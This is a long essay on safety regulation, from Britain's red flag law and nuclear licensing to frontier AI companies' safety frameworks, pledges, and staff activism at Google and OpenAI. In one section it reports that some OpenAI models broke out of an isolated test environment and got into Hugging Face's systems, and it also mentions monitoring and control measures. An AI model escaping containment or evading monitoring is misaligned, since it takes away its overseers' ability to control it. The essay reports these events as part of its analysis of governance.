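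Some rules prevent accidents mainly by keeping people from using the technology. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. It also required each vehicle to have a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag.

Parliament was worried about real dangers. The vehicles were steam engines that could weigh 12 tons or more and frightened horses, and members described fatal accidents. But horse-drawn carriage businesses and railway companies also lobbied for strict limits, which would protect them from competition. In 1878 Parliament dropped the national requirement for the flag and cut the distance to 20 yards, but it kept the person on foot. Light petrol cars were subject to these rules for heavy steam engines until 1896, when Parliament stopped requiring a person to walk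 ahead of them and raised their speed limit to 14 miles an hour.

The law probably did some harm to Britain's early car industry, since few people would buy a car that could not legally overtake a pedestrian. Critics often blame it for the country's late start in making cars, but Karl Benz did not build his first car until 1885, so the law held back petrol cars for about ten years, and by the First World War British companies were making more cars than German ones. The law may have done more damage to steam carriages, which had been running on British roads since the 1830s, though high tolls and competition from railways had already hurt them. There are no good figures on how many lives the law saved.

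### Nuclear power and coal

The case against nuclear regulation is more serious, because strict rules may have led to more deaths from coal pollution. From the early 1970s, American regulators added many safety requirements, often while plants were under construction, so builders had to redesign them and redo finished work. Plants completed in the late 1980s cost several times as much as those of the early 1970s, even after adjusting for inflation, and utilities burned more coal instead.

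Coal smoke kills far more people than nuclear power does. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson (2007) estimated in *The Lancet* that European coal power caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, while nuclear power caused fewer than 0.1. A terawatt-hour is roughly what 100,000 American homes use in a year. Edson Severnini (2017) found that after the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, shut two nuclear plants in 1985 over safety concerns, coal plants replaced most of the lost electricity. Air pollution rose near those coal plants, and babies born in the worst-affected places weighed less.

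Defenders of the rules reply that utilities were already cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island, because demand for electricity slowed after 1973 and interest rates rose. They add that poor management wasted a lot of money. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that indirect costs such as supervision and engineering accounted for more than half of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules create some of the need for supervision, however, so regulation could still explain part of that increase. Defenders also argue that the rules may have contributed to the low death rate, and that another serious accident could have ended public support for nuclear power.

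Regulation was probably a substantial cause of reactors' higher costs, but not the only one. No rule made coal plants pay for the harm from their smoke. If one had, expensive reactors would have competed with coal much better.

### Which features mattered?

Rules work better when companies can tell what they have to do. An employer can measure whether it meets the vinyl chloride limit of 1 part per million, whereas the steamboat inspectors of 1838 had to decide for themselves what "sound and fit for use" meant. Nuclear builders often had precise instructions, but the instructions changed. Clarity is not enough, however. The red flag law was clear, but it prescribed the same precaution for every vehicle, even a lighter car with better brakes. The vinyl chloride limit, by contrast, let companies find cheaper ways to meet it.

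Someone independent also has to check that companies follow the rules. The lottery studies found that visits from inspectors who could impose fines reduced injuries, while the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme did not reduce pollution even after it brought in outside auditors. The difference could be due to the penalties as much as to the inspectors' independence.

Workers can help by telling inspectors where to look. In *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace-Safety Enforcement*, Sojourner and Yang compared close union elections at about 31,000 workplaces. Where the union won, OSHA inspected more often, union representatives joined more of the inspections, and inspectors cited more violations and imposed larger penalties. In *The Elusive Union Safety Effect*, Morantz adds that when unions encourage workers to report injuries, employers with bad records pay more for workers'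 compensation insurance and so have more reason to improve.

More inspections may still have little effect on the average injury rate. The workplaces in Sojourner and Yang's study received about three inspections per hundred each year after the election. If a union doubled that rate, and each extra inspection cut injuries at the inspected workplace by 9 per cent for five years, average injuries would fall by only a little over 1 per cent. A study of close elections could easily miss a drop that small.

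Inspections are even rarer across American workplaces in general. In 2014, federal and state agencies carried out 83,380 inspections among 9.1 million private workplaces. At that rate, an inspector would visit the average workplace about once every 109 years. About half of all inspections follow a complaint or an accident, so where workers are afraid to complain, inspectors may not come until after an accident.

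## What have frontier AI companies promised, and what have they kept?

Frontier AI companies choose which dangers to test their models for, run most of the tests, and decide whether the results are good enough for release. Since 2023 the largest companies have made public promises about how they will do this, and they have kept many of the smaller ones. But the most demanding promise, to stop if they cannot make a model safe, has become weaker as the models have become more dangerous.

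### How a safety framework works

A safety framework starts with capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a company promises to act. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

The company then tests whether a model has reached the threshold. Testers may ask it hard questions about making weapons, or compare how well people do a related task with and without the model's help. Testers can easily underestimate a model this way, because it may do much better if it reasons step by step or if they take the best of several attempts.

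If the model reaches the threshold, the company has to apply certain safeguards. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic uses programs called classifiers to screen conversations for dangerous requests and answers. It pays outsiders to find ways around these classifiers. It also protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model without safeguards.

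The table compares Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| | Anthropic, version 3 (February 2026, with later revisions) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, loss of control |
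| What happens at a threshold | Anthropic applies its own planned safeguards and recommends stricter ones for the whole industry | A "High" model needs safeguards before release, and a "Critical" one also needs them during development | The company reviews a written argument that the model is safe enough to release |
| If competitors do less | Anthropic does not promise to follow the stricter recommendations alone | OpenAI may adjust its requirements | Google may make its own measures depend on what others do |
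| Who decides | Company leaders, with outside review of some reports | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |

In all three companies, insiders make the final decision, and all three have left themselves room to do less if their competitors do.

### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Among other things, they promised to have their own staff and outsiders test models before release, to protect model weights, and to publish reports on what their models could and could not do. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

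Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on how far their public behaviour matched these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security that they did not describe in public, so the scores measure disclosure as well as conduct, which is reasonable for promises that outsiders are supposed to rely on.

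At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to say which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. By late 2025, 12 companies had published a framework, though several signatories had not. Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025) graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Hardly any company had put a number on the risk it would accept or specified what would make it pause development.

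Companies promised less in two later agreements. One was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, they agreed on four layers of control: monitoring of each model, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. President Donald Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

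The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed in November 2026. Ten companies and six countries signed it, but Google, Meta and the American government did not. As The Next Web reported that month, signatories promised to warn one another of serious incidents and to allow outside testing where they thought it appropriate, but set no deadlines. Neither agreement sets a level of risk at which a company has to stop.

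### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs, and committed Anthropic to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. No law required this pledge, and a pause could have ruined a young company that depended on investors.

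For two years Anthropic mostly followed the policy. In a review of its first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted several lapses, such as finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It judged that none had made its models noticeably less safe. In May 2025 it applied stricter safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, before it was sure the model needed them.

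But Anthropic also relaxed some of its rules as they began to matter. After the late tests, it extended the time between rounds of testing from three months to six. Eight days before it first applied the stricter safeguards, it narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. The company called this a minor revision, but few outsiders could judge whether it was minor.

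Anthropic made the major change on 24 February 2026, when it rewrote the policy to separate measures it would take regardless of its competitors from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. It argued in the policy that the danger to the public depends on every developer, so if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic did promise to follow the stricter recommendations if it could be confident that its competitors were doing the same.

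This argument has some merit, since one laboratory's refusal was enough to defeat Szilard's plan for nuclear secrecy. But almost any company in a competitive industry can make it, as Belgian match makers did about white phosphorus.

Critics replied that competition was just as foreseeable in 2023, and that Anthropic could have written then that it would pause only when others did. Many readers had taken the pledge as unconditional. Anthropic also acknowledged in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which it paused and less careful companies overtook it, had not yet arisen. It therefore gave up the pledge before the pledge had required it to pause.

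In return, Anthropic offered more information. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and grades itself against a published list of safety goals. The goals are not firm commitments, but it has met some of them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological weapons safeguards almost three months early. In April 2026 it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside group that elects most of its board, ask for external reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, questioned the methods in one risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

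The exchange may be worthwhile if people use the information, as newspapers and campaigners could with the American register of toxic releases. But a report on whether an AI model might sabotage its developer is much harder for outsiders to judge, and Anthropic leaves out some passages for security reasons.

### OpenAI and the careless competitor

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, and allowed release only if the risk after safeguards was medium or lower. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI dropped this limit in April 2025. OpenAI can now release a model with High capabilities if it decides that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm.

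The two rules are more similar than they sound, because the old one also took safeguards into account. The main difference is that OpenAI no longer has to rate the risk that remains after safeguards. One critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praises the clearer structure and the new attention to models OpenAI uses internally, but concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

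The revision also added a clause that allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. The news report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) attributes the clause to growing competitive pressure. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions make the clause better than silently lowering standards. However, the clause still lets the least careful company influence how careful OpenAI is, and OpenAI alone judges whether it has met the conditions.

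Both companies' revisions are hard to reconcile with the commitments they signed in Seoul, whose promise to stop made no exception for what competitors did. The companies could answer that the commitments left each of them free to set its own limits. That is true, and this freedom was probably the commitments' greatest weakness.

OpenAI has broken at least one measurable promise. In July 2023 it said it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and people familiar with the work told reporters that the team had never received anything close to that amount.

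### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best evidence that an AI company will accept a large loss to keep a limit comes from the week Anthropic loosened its policy. Its contract with the US Defense Department, worth up to $200 million, barred the department from using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree, and officials threatened to label it a risk to the military supply chain, a designation meant for suppliers tied to foreign adversaries.

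Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the day before the deadline. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label, which threatened the company's sales to military contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department and said it contained similar limits. A year earlier, Google had dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

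Anthropic sued in two courts. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they looked like unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order while it considered the case, so part of the penalty stayed in force. Relations with the White House later improved enough for Amodei to sign the September accord there.

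The refusal passes most of the tests for conviction. Officials had openly threatened the penalty, so it was foreseeable, and the limits were in place before the dispute began. Anthropic did benefit, as Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store within days, and many AI researchers approved, which may have helped with hiring. But the company could not have counted on either, and a contractor that wanted only to make money would probably have signed.

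This case is unusual in the history of guardrails because the government pushed to remove the two limits. Steamboat owners and match makers, by contrast, resisted officials who wanted more safety. The limits also concerned how a customer could use Claude, so Anthropic could keep them without slowing its own research.

### Models that companies held back

Companies were holding back language models before most people had heard of such models. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because people might use it to write fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Many researchers thought the caution was a publicity stunt, though OpenAI had little to sell at the time.

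In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. Delaying wider release cost Anthropic sales. thezvi reproduces Amodei's list of costly choices, which includes this delay, the clash with the Defense Department, support for a California safety law and a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. thezvi accepts that these choices were expensive but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

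OpenAI slowed down after something had gone wrong. In July 2026 some of its models broke out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what it did next:

- It stopped running its most advanced models in research environments where they could execute code or reach the internet, then restarted each kind of work as it became secure enough.
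- It paused one form of training for two weeks on the models it intended to release, and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold.
- It extended automated monitoring to many more of its experiments. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers.

The framework probably deserves some credit too. OpenAI had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, at which the framework requires safeguards during development. OpenAI gave both the incident and this evidence as reasons for slowing down, and on 1 September it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI could decide for itself whether its safeguards were good enough for a public release, and Financial Express' *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold. Here’s why it matters* reports that it considered them good enough, with limits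 on access to the model's cyber abilities.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow down so that safety work could catch up. On 30 November he announced Anthropic's latest delay, a six-week postponement of the first stage of training its next model, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and that, according to Amodei, no incident had prompted the delay. Six weeks is substantial when leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

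But Amodei had plenty of other reasons to act. The Hugging Face incident had alarmed the public, Anthropic had disclosed incidents of its own, and members of Congress were proposing to ban superintelligent AI. He also asked for legislation in the same essay, so he was not obviously trying to prevent it.

Anthropic has committed to a much shorter wait before using a newly trained model to help develop later ones than its chief executive, Amodei, thinks the law should require. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company will wait 14 days. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Amodei suggested a legal requirement of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Companies that make concessions to avoid a law also tend to offer less than the law would require, but Anthropic says it cannot go much further alone.

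In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a company that adopts safety practices alone can still influence its competitors. He describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice, and he calls this a race to the top. Companies plausibly do copy practices to attract scarce staff, though Amodei is not a neutral source, since he runs Anthropic. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic also speeds up the race to build superintelligence, and that the safety standard at the "top" is still far too low.

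### Which promises cost something?

The tests for tracing a guardrail's origin also help to separate the stronger promises from the weaker ones.

| Promise or action | Cost to the company | What came before it | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Low | A request from the president | Nobody directly |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 | Potentially very high, but never tested | No law or accident | Anthropic, which removed it |
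| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Potentially very high | A request from governments | Nobody directly |
| Anthropic's refusal of Pentagon terms, 2026 | High | Pressure to drop the limits | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's training pause, 2026 | Moderate | Its models' attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| White House accord, 2026 | Low so far | Several incidents, and a request from the president | Nobody directly |
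| Anthropic's six-week delay, 2026 | Moderate | Public alarm and proposed bans | Anthropic |

The 2023 pledge and the refusal of the Pentagon's terms are evidence that developers sometimes restrain themselves without being forced to. But the companies gave up a limit on how fast they could develop their product, which matters more in a race than the limit they kept on how a customer could use it. Most of these cases also come from one company, whose founders set it up partly because they were worried about safety, so they do not show how the others would behave.

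Negligence law may make voluntary promises easier to enforce. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, even if a whole industry does less. In 1932 a court held a tugboat owner responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the boat had no working radio, although most tugs had none. A lawyer could similarly argue that a published framework shows what a reasonable AI company would do. This argument works only after somebody has been hurt, and it gives companies a reason to promise less.

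California and the European Union now also attach legal duties to safety frameworks, and companies have responded by writing separate compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) uses its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law and explains its legal compliance in another document. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complains that Anthropic's compliance document is weaker than its main policy and has no binding rules on models that only its own staff use.

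Outside auditors could at least check whether companies do what they have written. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they could rule out serious deception. The paper found that the best current practice reached only the lowest level and that the top two were not yet technically possible. Companies could also influence when assessments took place, what they covered and whether they were published. Anthropic has since begun letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's, which could be a considerable improvement if they are free to report what they find.

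### A regulator run by the industry

If companies weaken their promises because they fear competitors, one answer is to bind them all to the same rules. In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) proposes copying the way America regulates stockbrokers. Every brokerage firm has to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules for more than 3,000 firms, inspects them, and can fine them or ban them for life. The industry funds FINRA through fees, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and hears appeals.

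For AI, Congress would create a supervising agency and require every company above a certain size to join an industry body. Thomas suggests using the Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary group that included every major American developer except xAI in April 2026. Each member would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. Small changes, such as an updated test, could take effect immediately, and the agency could reverse them later. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to complete further tests before release. If the developer released the model without completing them, the industry body could suspend it, and the agency might be able to sue if the body did nothing.

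This design would fix several faults of the current promises. No company could withdraw from the scheme or rewrite its rules on its own, and developers' staff would supply knowledge that government inspectors often lack. Because every major developer would belong and a regulator could step in, the design is closer to INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, than to the chemical industry's Responsible Care.

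Competition made Anthropic's pledge risky to keep, but the company chose to abandon it. Thomas probably overstates this part of the case by arguing that competition left Anthropic "no choice", since the company wrote that the situation it was worried about had not happened yet.

Industry control of the body is the more serious problem. Thomas accepts that financial regulators of this kind have had scandals, and that an AI body might have only about a dozen members, each with great political influence. Independent directors, whistleblower protection and a determined agency would help. But INPO's members hardly competed, whereas AI companies would write rules for their direct competitors. They might agree on lax rules, or on tests that suited their existing models.

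An American body would also have no authority over Chinese developers, and Amodei gives this as a reason not to stop altogether. According to Mathur, he estimates that Chinese developers are six to twelve months behind. American companies could keep that lead under common rules that slowed them all by a few months, but they would probably lose it in a long pause unless China agreed to one too.

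## What have workers achieved over AI?

When competition pressures AI companies to weaken their promises, their staff can push back. Skilled researchers are hard to replace and often learn of a problem before anyone outside the company does. They have won several promises about safety and ethics, but employers could withdraw most of them, and Google withdrew the best known. Actors and screenwriters, who mainly fear that AI will replace them, have won narrower terms, but these are in union contracts, so studios cannot drop them whenever they like.

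### Google's promise not to build weapons

In 2017 the US Defense Department started Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out people and vehicles in drone video. Early in 2018 Google employees learned that their company was supplying some of the software. Thousands signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract, and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, which ran until 2019. A week later Pichai published AI principles that included a promise not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violated internationally accepted norms.

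The protest almost certainly caused both decisions. Google had been defending the work as non-offensive, and no law or accident forced it to stop. The contract was small, reportedly about $9 million at first, but the pledge may have cost Google more later. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some required security certifications, so the principles may not have been decisive.

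Project Maven continued without Google. According to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, the United States has reportedly used the project for targeting in the war with Iran. The workers changed what their employer did, but they had no power over the Pentagon's other suppliers.

Google removed the pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. In a blog post written with a colleague, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, argued that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Staff had never had a contract binding Google to the pledge. They had also lost some of their influence. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites current and former employees who blamed layoffs and cost-cutting.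 The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026) reports that in 2024 Google fired 28 employees who had protested against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply computing and AI to the Israeli government.

In March 2026, soon after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*. The next month, Google agreed to let the Defense Department use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", although more than 600 of its employees objected.

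The reported terms of Google's Pentagon AI deal exclude domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". These exclusions resemble what the staff had asked for, so their letter may have had some effect. But Google would have trouble enforcing them because, according to Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*, it has no right to control or veto how the government uses the technology.

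### The DeepMind union

Staff at DeepMind's London office responded by seeking union recognition, which would oblige Google to bargain with a union representing them. No other frontier AI company has a recognised union. The organisers want Google to stop the Israeli and US militaries from using its AI, restore the 2018 pledge, create an independent ethics body and give each employee the right to refuse a project on moral grounds.

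In April, members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind voted on whether to seek recognition, and 98 per cent were in favour. The result is a poor guide to what other staff think because, as Google pointed out, the workforce as a whole did not vote.

Google refused voluntary recognition in May but offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service, which it called a standard next step (Muvija M, 2026, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*). The talks produced no agreement. A union official said that management had treated them as a box-ticking exercise, while Google said it had acted in good faith throughout (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot*, summarising a WIRED report). On 12 November two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, applied to the Central Arbitration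 Committee, the tribunal that can compel an employer to recognise a union.

*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), an article in the newsletter Hard Reset, reports that as of 1 December the organisers expected a ballot of 1,000 to 1,200 people but had no date for it. The newsletter's publisher, The Worker Agency, is a communications firm that works on labour campaigns, so the article may overstate the workers' bargaining position.

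A recent change in British law will help the unions. They now need only a majority of the votes cast, whereas before April 2026 they also needed the support of 40 per cent of everyone in the group. If 600 people out of 1,000 voted, 301 votes would now be enough, compared with 400 under the old rule. But the unions could still lose. In November 2026 the British staff of Rockstar Games, which makes Grand Theft Auto, cast 75.3 per cent of their votes against recognition, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). Once the committee accepts an application, it cannot accept another from the same union for the same group for three years.

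Even if the union won recognition, Google would not have to discuss its military contracts. The government's guidance, *Statutory Recognition*, limits compulsory bargaining to pay, hours and holidays. Steinhorn reports that Google is already relying on this limit, and Google appears to be right about the law. Google could agree to discuss other subjects, but the union would have to persuade it to do so.

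DeepMind staff have talked about "research strikes", which would mean stopping work that might significantly improve Gemini. British law protects strikers only if the dispute is mainly about matters such as their terms of employment or duties. A demand for the right to refuse military work probably meets that test better than a demand that Google cancel a contract. So far staff have mostly just discussed the idea. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, used sick leave and holiday to stop working after Google announced the Pentagon deal, and she resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes her time off as a personal sick-out.

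### Who is allowed to speak?

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and never to reveal that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused could lose all the equity they had already earned, which Piper thought was probably worth millions of dollars. The programmer Willison quotes this part of her report on his blog.

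Within about a week OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's equity and released most former employees from the promise. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, had refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth by refusing.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn". They asked AI companies to:

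- stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risks
- let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- allow open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets
- not punish people who reveal confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last request was the most ambitious, because it would let an employee decide when a danger justified revealing a secret. The letter helped persuade legislators to consider legal protection for AI whistleblowers, though it did not bind any company.

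More than two years later, DeepMind turned out to have a similar clause. When Liguori resigned, she told the BBC that her contract barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life. Andreas Kirsch, a scientist who had left earlier that month, published the wording. He said he had raised the problem through a formal disclosure in September and nothing had changed. After the publicity, Google changed its position in nine days. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that a Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. By 3 November Google had removed the lifetime restriction from new contracts.

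Existing contracts stayed as they were, though Steinhorn reports that Google is considering changing them. British law already voids any clause that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as reporting a danger to health and safety, so Google gave up less than the wording of the clause suggests. Still, one employee thought the clause was meant to intimidate people, which it could have done even if a court would not have enforced it.

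### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face attack. He said he was told verbally, without any details, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He also said that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents were thinking.

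Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces several of their statements.

In a statement that appears in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said an investigation found that three safety researchers it had fired had broken clear rules on sensitive information. It said the breach of trust went beyond what their public letter covered, and denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI did not say what the further breach was, and said it generally keeps individual employment matters private.

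Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and both accounts may be partly true. A researcher could break a rule about confidential information by giving an evaluator something it needed to know. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, notes that most commentators outside OpenAI believed the researchers because of the company's record. That record includes a similar dispute from April 2024, when OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling superintelligent AI, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner later said that he had shared a harmless document with outside researchers, and that a memo he sent the board about weak security had contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI denied that the memo was the reason.

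Even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing people, the dismissals will probably make staff more careful about what they tell evaluators, who depend on employees to tell them where to look. OpenAI also promised to finish contracts with outside safety assessors within weeks. Whether it does so, and how freely its staff can talk to the assessors, will be better evidence of its intentions than either side's statement.

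### A petition that executives could sign

Workers asked very little of their employers in the largest staff petition on AI safety. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. Nearly 1,400 eventually signed, which Wang guessed was 8 to 10 per cent of everyone at the frontier companies.

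Amodei signed the petition too, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory, according to *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* (Metz and Ghaffary). *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea. Staff therefore did not have to force this position on unwilling managers. The petition may still have helped, because an executive who privately wants to slow down can do so more easily after learning that many people at competing companies want the same. By contrast, the employees who opposed Google's Pentagon deal were asking their own employer to give up a customer, and Google signed the deal anyway.

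### Why American staff have less power than they seem to

Most frontier AI companies are American, and American labour law is better suited to disputes about pay than about what a company makes. Under the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, an employer must bargain with a recognised union over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". A union could argue that some safety measures are conditions of employment, but it would struggle to argue the same about the choice of customers. In 1981 the Supreme Court held that a cleaning company did not have to bargain over its decision to stop serving a nursing home, but did have to bargain over the effects on the cleaners. By similar reasoning, a union at an AI company might win staff the right to transfer away from a military project without winning any say over the project itself.

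The Act also excludes supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to hire, discipline or direct others. Leading a research team does not automatically make someone a supervisor, but many senior researchers would probably count as one. They are often the people whose departure would harm the company most.

Strikers have limited protection too. A 1938 Supreme Court decision lets employers hire permanent replacements for people who strike over pay or conditions. Strikers who are replaced go on a list for future vacancies instead of getting their jobs back. An employer cannot permanently replace strikers if its own violation of labour law caused the strike. Leading AI researchers are harder to replace than most workers, which reduces the risk for them but not for everyone in the company.

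Researchers also have a lot to lose by leaving. They may hold unvested shares, sometimes worth millions of dollars, which they lose if they resign before a set date. Someone on an H-1B visa, the usual visa for skilled foreign staff, generally has 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. In Britain, some senior DeepMind researchers cannot work elsewhere for up to a year after they resign, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*. They still receive pay during that time, but a year is a long absence from a field that changes so quickly.

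### Promising to resign together

A threat of mass resignation has worked once at a frontier AI company. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, its chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within five days, and most of the board left.

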